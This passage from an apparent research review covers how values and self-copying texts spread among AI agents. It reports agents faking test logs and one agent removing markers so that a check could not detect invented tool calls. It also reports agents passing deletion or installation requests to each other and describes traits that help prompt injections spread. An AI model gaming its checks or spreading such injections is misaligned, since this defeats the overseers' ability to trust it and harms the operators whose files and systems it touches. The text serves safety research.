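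After a small drop in the second round, the infection rates for the four texts stayed roughly constant. This is much better evidence of contagion than the team experiment gave, because every new infection after the first round came from an agent that had itself caught the text.

### How many meetings growth requires

Let *p* be the probability that an infected agent passes the text on when it meets a fresh one, and let *m* be the number of fresh agents it meets while it still has the text. The reproduction number, the average number of agents to which one infected agent passes the text, is

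*R* = *m* × *p*.

The number of infected agents tends to grow when *R* is above 1, that is, when *m* is greater than 1/*p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured *p* for agents that kept the text in different places. The last column follows from their figures.

| Where the infected agent has the text | Passed on | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient | Meetings needed for growth |
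|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% | More than 1.6 |
| SOUL.md, caught from another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% | More than 1.8 |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | More than 5.9 |

Text in SOUL.md is in an agent's prompt whenever the agent starts work. If the text is in another file, the agent often overlooks it or ignores the request in it, and never mentions it to the next agent. Transmission is therefore about three times as likely when agents can rewrite an instruction file that loads automatically.

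Of the agents that caught a text from another agent, 88% stored it in SOUL.md and 12% elsewhere. If each new generation has the same mix, the average chance of transmission is 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, or about 50%. Each infected agent then has to meet more than about two fresh agents for the text to spread.

With three meetings, *R* is 1.5, and one infected agent leads on average to about 58 new infections in the tenth generation. With one meeting, *R* is 0.5, and the average in the tenth generation is 0.001.

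An *R* above 1 does not guarantee that a text takes off. Let *q* be the probability that a line starting from one infected agent eventually dies out. With three meetings and *p* = 0.5, each meeting must either fail or start a line that dies out later, so

*q* = (0.5 + 0.5*q*)³.

The relevant solution is about 0.24. Roughly one introduction in four would disappear by chance, even though the text spreads well on average.

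Growth also slows as fewer agents remain susceptible to the text. If *R* starts at 1.5, the number of new infections begins to fall once fewer than two thirds of the agents are susceptible, whether the others already have the text or a warning protects them.

How long agents keep a text also matters. Suppose an agent meets two new agents a day. A text in one of its ordinary files, with *p* = 0.17, would die out if operators cleared the files every day, because *R* would be 0.34. If they cleared them once a week, *R* would be about 2.4.

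I would be wary of applying the 50% figure to real systems, because the researchers bred the texts on the models they mainly tested, and the agents had little to do besides talk to their assigned partners.

### The text can outlast its ideology

The most important result for value drift comes from the ideological texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran them through the chain for up to ten rounds and kept any agent whose files contained text likely to be passed on, whether or not that text still promoted the original ideology. They measured the ideology separately with indirect questions. For the AI welfare ideology, for instance, they asked an agent for advice on shutting down a fleet of outdated agents and scored the answer from 0 to 2.

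For some texts, the ideology score fell from round to round but the infection rate did not. One began with a request that agents write down their position on AI rights. In later rounds, agents still invited each other to treat other minds as real but no longer stated the position on rights. Another began as an argument for American dominance, based on agents' dependence on American technology, and became a remark about the agents' processors and operating system.

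Part of the change came from merging. Agents were often reluctant to replace their existing SOUL.md, so they combined the new text with the standard file, which tells them to be helpful. Late versions of an AI supremacy text included the standard file's language about being resourceful and direct, and described agents waiting for humans to set their goals. Agents also reworded the text when they passed it on, and their versions tended to become easier for other agents to accept.

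Versions that agents were unlikely to pass on dropped out of the chain, but versions that had lost their content did not, as with the story in Hintze's replicators. The loss may even have helped the text spread, since recipients have less to object to in a milder message. The experiment does not show how much of the change came from that advantage and how much from the way agents reword text.

An operator who only counted infected agents would see a stable number and miss that the ideology was changing. An operator who searched for the original ideology might conclude that the infection was gone while agents were still copying its successor into their files.

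Exact copying could preserve the ideology. When the researchers bred new texts and scored them on both spread and ideology, the search produced texts that included a request for agents to copy at least part of them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant, and the texts that worked on it relied on additional files. Some of the new texts kept their ideology mostly intact over many rounds.

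Many others did well in the search but not later. The search tested texts over only two steps, which makes slow decay hard to notice. An ideology with a 90% chance of surviving each step survives two steps 81% of the time but ten steps only 35% of the time.

### Variants that spread better

The action texts also asked for exact copying, but agents sometimes changed them. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed all four for 20 rounds of 20 meetings each. They erased every file except SOUL.md between rounds so they could compare the versions directly.

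All four texts reached the last round. Changes to the deletion and version-control texts soon disappeared, and most surviving copies were identical to the originals. The installation text lost much of its wording and then stayed fairly stable. The cryptocurrency text split into two groups, one that gradually moved away from the original and one that no longer resembled it.

The researchers then tested the surviving variants in 50 new meetings each. Some variants of the cryptocurrency and installation texts infected more agents than the originals. Successful changes included naming an agent that had supposedly introduced the text, adding a list of previous carriers, and replacing a command with a softer request. Some versions of the cryptocurrency text had also acquired a passage that encouraged agents to keep changing it.

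This satisfies the three conditions for Darwinian evolution without a researcher rewriting the text between rounds. The new meetings help separate selection from luck, but 50 meetings is a small sample. A measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between variants could be due to chance.

Each round also used new agents, which could edit only their own files. We can therefore infer little from the runs about a lasting population in which agents repeatedly edit each other's instructions and several such texts compete for the same file.

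The bred texts shared a peculiar style, with frequent references to consciousness, persistence, resonance and networks of nodes. Most of this style came from the language model that wrote the texts, Kimi K2.5, rather than from selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the texts it wrote before any selection and in 99% of the successful ones. References to a coming unity or convergence fell from 50% to 14%.

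The style does seem to help texts spread somewhat, especially those with harmful ideologies. Texts usually spread less after a model rewrote them without it. The researchers also found a direction in the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, that corresponds to the style. Strengthening it made the models contact other agents more often, but this could be because the texts used to find the direction contained appeals to spread the message, not because of the style itself.

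### Which agents pass a text on

How well a model resisted depended on what the text asked for.

| Model | AI welfare (team of six) | AI supremacy (team of six) | Action texts (chain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |

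DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were also susceptible to AI supremacy. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted the action texts, but less strongly when its SOUL.md was empty. The study appeared in August 2026 and did not test later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Haiku and GPT-5.4 rejected an openly harmful ideology but passed requests for harmful actions on to other agents. The requests that spread gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as describing file deletion as routine housekeeping. Whether an agent passes on a request seems to depend on how harmful it looks to the agent, which can differ from how much damage it does.

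Sonnet instead refused because it treated self-copying as harmful in itself. Even when the researchers planted an action text in its own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. A search for harmless action texts that Sonnet would spread also failed.

The agents' existing instructions and situation also affected how the texts spread. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible than those with the standard one. A distinctive personality did not reliably protect agents, and an agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted the installation text in character. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mostly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't mention them. Agents trusted the messages less when the prompt presented the conversation as part of a social network.

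A warning had by far the largest effect. The researchers added a short paragraph to the standard SOUL.md that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request that came with an instruction to pass it on. The action texts then stopped spreading completely. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its own SOUL.md.

The researchers then tried to breed texts that would get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond the first recipient. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The test used only Haiku, and the search had always relied on explicit requests to spread, which are what the warning describes. A text that agents copy without being asked to might spread further.

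The warning could also block useful advice. An agent that follows it should refuse the earlier example's line about backing up the database, because that line asks agents to add it to other files.

### Social networks and email

Agents on open networks encounter many more agents, but each encounter may have less influence. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to breed posts that would spread there. To spread, a post had to get an agent to read it, save its content and, after losing its context, publish a new post that infected another agent. Some posts infected a first agent, but none infected a second. Other posts competed for the agents' attention, and infected agents diluted the message in their own posts.

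The researchers had more success when ordinary software did the copying. They changed the installation script so that running it overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with an infected version. They tested only one step of transmission, which succeeded about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and never on Haiku.

They also searched the real Moltbook for signs of spread, using posts up to March 18, 2026. About 700,000 posts remained after they removed a large spam campaign. Roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, looked like attempts to start a self-spreading message. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at the same regular intervals. Some other agents reposted as requested, but posting ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, as one would expect with *R* below 1. An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main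 promoter slowed down, though people may have helped to spread it.

OpenAI found self-copying text while looking for weaknesses in its own models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models so that OpenAI can fix their vulnerabilities before wider deployment. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), while training GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI began requiring this kind of attack to also make the target repeat the injection in a public output. OpenAI described the results on September 25 in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist".

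In the simplest example, an email contained hidden instructions that changed the language of an assistant's reply and led the assistant to quote the whole email, including those instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more damaging cases. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file, and another injection led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. These agents ran on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In another case, GPT-5.5 followed a series of Slack messages and reposted the injection at the end.

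OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. The examples leave *p* unknown because transmission also requires the recipient to act on the text and copy it again. In the virus chain, agents that had picked up a text in SOUL.md tried to pass it on in 77% of meetings, and about 71% of those attempts succeeded, which gives the 55% in the table.

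The warning that worked so well on Haiku may not work against emails like OpenAI's example. The hidden instructions in that email gave an ordinary office reason for quoting a message in full, rather than asking the assistant to spread an idea, so an agent watching for requests to pass something on might not recognise one. OpenAI is now training future models against self-copying injections, and CBINEWS quotes the company as saying it expects those models to resist them better. To test the warning directly, researchers could give the recipients of such emails their own assistants, with and without the warning, and count how many replies still contain the instructions after several exchanges.

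## How values change when models choose each other's training data

A value that a model learns from its training data is harder to remove than a self-copying message, because the value is in the model's weights, while operators can delete the message from the agents' files. In AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, a group of AI agents had to fine-tune (further train) another model to lead them, and the agents produced the training data. The first draft of the data came from the fastest writer, Claude Opus 4.7, which drafted ten scenarios with the desired answers while the other agents were still getting oriented.

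A model can also influence another without writing anything, by choosing which answers the other trains on. To work out how this changes values, we have to separate the effect of the choice from the effect of the training that follows. Evolutionary biologists have long had equations that do this.

### Selection and transmission

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

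Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

The population can be anything with ancestors and descendants, including a set of answers.

- *z* is one member's score on the trait of interest, *z̄* is the population's average score, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- *w* is a member's fitness: the share of the next generation that descends from it, divided by its share of the present one. Fitness averages 1.
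- Δ*z* is the difference between a member's score and the average score of its offspring.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and score, which is positive if high-scoring members leave more offspring. This is the selection part.
- E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by fitness. This is the transmission part.

If some variants leave more copies by luck, that also affects the covariance, so the equation doesn't separate neutral drift from selected change unless *w* stands for expected fitness.

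The Price equation follows from its own definitions, so it is always true but cannot predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is what somebody learning the game needs to know. Frank (2012) also defends the equation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* as an exact restatement that makes the role of selection easier to see.

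The breeder's equation does make a forecast, at the cost of an extra assumption:

*R* = *h*² *S*.

The selection differential, *S*, is the average of the selected parents minus the average of all potential parents. The response, *R*, is the average of the offspring minus the average of all potential parents. Heritability, *h*², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, a farmer breeds from sheep that average 5 kg, and heritability is 0.4. The next generation should average 4.4 kg. In Price's terms, selection added 1 kg and transmission took away 0.6 kg, because much of the selected sheep's advantage came from factors lambs don't inherit, such as good pasture.

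Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the usual form of the breeder's equation assumes that traits are normally distributed, and that heritability can change as selection proceeds. Forecasts are therefore less reliable over many generations than over one.

### A judge in the training loop

In a five-week project that appeared in July 2026, a researcher applied these ideas to two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Fine-tuning first gave the models a value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency towards insecure code. Each round then went as follows:

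1. The model writes six candidate answers to each prompt. These are its pool.
2. A judge, which can be a language model or a fixed rule, compares each candidate with an alternative answer and keeps the two it prefers.
3. The model trains on the kept answers.
4. The researcher measures the value again on separate prompts.

For gambling, the value was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the value was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure its answers were.

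The forecast needs two measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the value scores within a pool. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, so it is 1 if the judge always prefers more of the value and −1 if it always prefers less. The expected change is then

kept mean − pool mean = spread × agreement.

The rule also assumes that training moves the model all the way to the mean of the kept data. In the breeder's equation, the product is *S*, and this assumption means that *h*² equals 1.

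The rule needs no further factor partly because the judge kept two answers out of six. If scores are normally distributed, the best two of six average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's own scale, which is close to 1. If the judge kept the best two of 20, the average would be about 1.6, and the product would have to be multiplied by that.

| Forecast | Average error of the rule | Average error of assuming no change |
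|---|---|---|
| Next round's value, from the answers the judge kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Final value, from first-round measurements only | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The second row is more impressive because its forecast uses nothing measured after the first round. Its advantage is also larger because values moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so assuming no change is often nearly right for a single late round. Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for about 80% of the variation in the difference between the kept and pool means.

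The researcher then added random errors to the rule, matched in size to those seen in the experiment. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 versus 1.20 times per run). The ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

Two interventions tested whether changing spread or agreement changes the outcome. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another run, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale. Replacing the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer set agreement to −1, and the value came back down. Each intervention is a single experiment, so the results make it more plausible that spread and agreement cause the value to move, but don't establish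 it.

The experiment was also limited to short loops, a simple training method, two model families and two narrow values. Most of the remaining error came from changes in how much the judge agreed with a value during a run. Even an unchanged judge can agree more or less with a value when it sees different answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this was enough to make some values rise and others fall.

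### When the judge changes too

Suppose a pool of six answers has a mean of 0.40 and a spread of 0.20, and agreement is 0.5. The expected mean of the kept answers is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50. For example, the answers might score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the judge might keep the 0.8 and one of the 0.2s, which average 0.50.

After training on the kept answers, the model writes a new pool with a mean of 0.50. If these answers are more alike, with a spread of 0.15, the mean of the next kept answers is 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.575. If the spread continues to shrink by a quarter each round, the mean levels off at 0.80 because the answers become too similar for the judge's choices to change it.

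Models did not train each other in the July experiment, so what follows is an extension of its rule, not a result. In this extension, the judge belongs to the population and trains on the same answers, so its values move with everyone else's. Its agreement is 5 × (population mean − 0.30), limited to between −1 and 1.

At a mean of 0.40, agreement is 0.5, so the first round raises the mean to 0.50, as before. Agreement is then 1, and the second round raises the mean to 0.65 instead of 0.575. A population that starts at 0.20 falls to 0.10 and then to the bottom of the scale. The fixed judge would have raised the mean from either starting point. When the judge's values change with the population's, the direction depends on the starting point, and chance can determine the direction for a population close to 0.30.

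The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the instability. The blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* found in a toy model that a judge and a model that adapt to each other do not settle down, and that updating the judge more slowly helps. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from real language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy and a mystical style they call "bliss". In one setup, each round trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, so the standard changed along with the model. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round built on the last model's weights, in some runs until they reached an extreme, but this growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original weights.

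Roe and colleagues also trained models on their predecessors' outputs without any such preference. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and grew in only 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. In Price's terms, there was no selection, and transmission alone seldom increased a trait. Traits did grow without a judge in the self-distillation experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but a cue in the prompt pushed every round in the same direction. When traits grew in Roe and colleagues' runs without a preference, the text usually got worse. One "lucky" model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which a developer would easily notice. Growth under preference training damaged the text less, so it would be easier to overlook.

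### Selecting for a test score

So far the judge's preferences have concerned the value itself, but developers more often select models by a test that is only partly related to what they want. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models selected this way. Each model is just a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

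The correlation *ρ* between the two numbers plays much the same part as agreement. If both are normally distributed around zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π,

which is 25% for *ρ* = 0, about 10% for *ρ* = 0.8 and zero for *ρ* = 1. With *ρ* = 0, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%. It removed beliefs that hurt the test score, and half of the beliefs that help the score are deceptive when the two numbers are unrelated.

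In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies. The descendants of a few high-scoring models take over, and whatever beliefs those models hold become fixed, meaning that every model has them. A deceptive belief can become fixed this way even at *ρ* = 0.8. Stronger selection sped up fixation but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% came from the deceptive group, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, and when 50% did, the final figure was 55.3%. The increase from 10% to 31.8% is less alarming than it looks, because the 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 31.8% also includes any belief from the other groups that helps the score and has negative value.

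Random mutation let the models reach much higher test scores, but under strong selection their true value fell slightly. Eicher tried several remedies:

- **Changing the tests** to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone.
- **Improving the evaluators**, so that test scores tracked true value better over time, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores.
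- **Both together, with mutation**, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same.

The paper's conclusion says the last combination improved all three measures, but its test found no significant change in the score (*p* = 0.554). Eicher also didn't test the interventions in pairs, so we can't tell whether all of them are necessary. Deceptive beliefs disappeared completely only when score and value were perfectly correlated. The simulation contains no language models and its "beliefs" never interact, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems, although the mechanism requires only a test that is an imperfect guide to value.

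### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful developer might inspect the training data for signs of an unwanted value. The subliminal learning mentioned earlier, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, shows why that can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
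2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the models' shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change *d*. On any input, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. How far this step points towards the teacher depends on

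*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. To this approximation, matching the teacher on any data at all, even numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher. If the two models start from very different weights, *d* is not small and the argument fails.

Experiments broadly fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared start is not necessary for transfer but matters a great deal. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted a run as a transfer if the student's preference exceeded that of every control.

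| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same design, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Skills can pass between models the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 60% after training on a better teacher's answers to general requests, but a student built on a different model gained nothing.

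Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and that it disappears when training changes all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it when all the weights changed, though in a much smaller model. The effect can also depend heavily on context. One student model in the Nief study mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the standing instruction used in its training, but in only 13% without it. A developer who tests a student only under unfamiliar instructions could therefore miss the trait.

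For models that judge one another's data, the most relevant result needs no specially written text. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* starts with an ordinary collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and selects pairs by how a trait would affect a model's preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the score for each pair as

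[log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *s*)] − [log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)],

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, *s* is an instruction that gives the model the trait, and *p* is the probability it assigns to an answer. If the instruction changes the odds in favour of the preferred answer from 2:1 to 3:1, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs strengthens the trait in the student more than training on random pairs does, and it works even when the student is a different model.

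The rule from the July experiment does not account for this. If no answer visibly expresses the value, the measured spread is zero, so the rule predicts no change, yet the student still changes. In that experiment, researchers calculated the scores deliberately. An ordinary judge with the trait would probably have a weaker effect because it would also have many other preferences, but the effect could occur without anyone intending it.

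Ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families too. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B wrote answers with a favourable attitude to subjects such as Catholicism or New York City. Even after heavy filtering to remove any mention of the subject, training on the answers gave Qwen and OLMo models the same preference. Using different base models is therefore a good defence against traits hidden in numbers, but not against traits hidden in prose or in the choice of examples. Testing only for the teacher's trait may also be too narrow, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that similar traits sometimes increase more than the original one.

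### A related effect without training

Agents can influence one another in a similar way just by exchanging messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six agents running on the same model in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. They told the first agent that it loved a three-digit number and asked it to spread that love. They had chosen the number because it made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, as 613 did for lions. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

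Talking about any number can shift a model's answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. Numbers chosen for lions made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often as random numbers did, and the sixth agent about twice as often. The effect was clear for nearly all of the ten animals in the first three agents, but for only three animals by the sixth agent.

The researchers also looked for numbers that affected truthfulness in a chain of three agents. The best and worst numbers differed by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points on a multiple-choice test. With both, the agents were less accurate than before any conversation, but far more accurate than when they were openly instructed to give misaligned answers.

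Weckbecker and colleagues changed no weights and measured each agent with the messages still in its context, so clearing the conversation should remove the effect. The effect could last if the messages later became training data. They suggest studying that combination but did not test it.

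## Agents that rewrite agent code, and who does the selecting

A change to an agent's code, unlike the influence of a message, stays until someone reverts it, and every agent built from that code inherits it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents make such changes themselves. The name refers to an older theoretical machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. The newer system relies on tests instead of proofs.

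### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The language model inside the agent never changes, only the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high test score raises an agent's chances, and having many working children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
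2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The search program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The search program discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves improvements such as more precise editing tools and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt. These improvements also worked with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first solved 19% of tasks and the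 best solved 59.5%.

Keeping weak agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse.

### Better scores without the work

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of its own project, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as having passed.

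Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this problem. Their software put special markers around the record of every real tool call. A model that invents a tool call tends to imitate the format of earlier records, so a marker in the model's own text reveals a fake. Agents scored higher if this check found no fakes, up to a maximum of 2.0.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the markers from the logging code, although its instructions said not to change them. It still invented tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. They caught the change because the archive records every edit.

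The edit looks like routine tidying, and its comments describe a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers". The code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check, but the search program would reward the edit either way. If both agents had the same number of children, agent 114 would be more likely than agent 96 to be chosen as a parent, and its children would inherit the altered log.

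### Agents that borrow from each other

In the original system, each agent learns only from its own line, but several successors share improvements between lines. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, select two parents at a time and show each the other's code changes and test logs. Each parent then rewrites its own code. Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced about as many agents.

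In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, then adapts what it learns to its own code without copying any source files. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this and other changes raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) goes further and merges the code of two parent programs. A separate language model receives both programs, along with examples of their successes and failures, and writes a child that combines them. The system keeps the five highest-scoring programs. The paper illustrates the method with a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. One parent checks that the result equals 24, and the child inherits this check. Given examples of failed answers, the merging model also adds a check that each number appears exactly once.

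GRAFT averaged 82.0% on six sets of tasks, against 72.2% for the best competing method. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, showing the merging model examples of past runs raised the score from 56.7% to 91.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this partly to agents converting answers into the format the grader expected, which is a useful adaptation to the test but little evidence of mathematical ability.

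In a system that merges code from different agents, a child could combine agent 114's logging change with better tools from another line. The logging change could then become common even if agent 114's own line died out. Boudry and Friederich argue that mixed lines of descent weaken natural selection. For this reason, their argument applies to whole agents, but less to pieces of code that merging passes on intact.

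Other successors hand agents more of the experimenter's job.

- *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that produces their future modifications.
- In *Organon* (2026), which searches for better programs, the agent running the search introduced its own ways of combining them. On one programming-contest problem it borrowed from the strongest program outside the parent's ancestry, which ended a run of 20 attempts without progress.
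- *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) searches for better evaluators as well as better agents. A new evaluator has to pass a check against known correct answers that no evaluator can influence.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, changes how the search picks parents by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Pooling would have exposed the fast variant in Hintze's experiment, whose offspring could not replicate, but not agent 114, because descendants that inherit the missing markers would also get high scores.

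### What declined as agents improved themselves

None of these systems selects for safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, measured how safety changes when agents modify their own memory, workflow, tools or weights. For memory and workflow, it compared agents' responses to requests for harmful code before and after the modification.

| What changed | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
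|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The memory held strategies that the agent had distilled from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. The baseline agent had no memory, so part of the drop in refusals might come from having any long text about coding in the prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

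The workflow came from a search for higher scores on a standard programming test. The winning version wrote three answers and selected one. The selection step helped with ordinary programming but made the agent more dangerous when it received harmful requests. The step could choose a working attack over a harmless simulation because the attack was more detailed.

For tools, the study measured how often agents were unsafe but had no earlier rate for comparison. In 25 test cases, agents built on eight models created insecure tools or used tools insecurely 65.5% of the time. When agents considered adopting public software that contained hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling that model to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

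Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. Two models became less safe over 200 steps of self-training. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites did neither after training itself. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

Memory could also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Its safety was stable for a long period and then collapsed around round 60, so a developer who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning.

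### Programs that overwrite each other

Digital Red Queen, a project of MIT and Sakana AI, tests new programs against earlier winners, whereas the experiments above keep the same test as the agents change. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors compete in a shared memory of about 8,000 cells. Code and data occupy the same space, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions and crash it. A warrior can also copy itself to several places, which makes it harder to disable.

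*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) starts with one warrior and uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify challengers. The search groups challengers by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best in each group. The overall winner joins the list of opponents, whose code stays fixed, and the next round looks for a warrior that does well against the whole list.

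A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over time, and the warriors still running share them, so a warrior earns more by crashing an opponent earlier. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

A single round produces specialists. The researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the opponents, but the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%.

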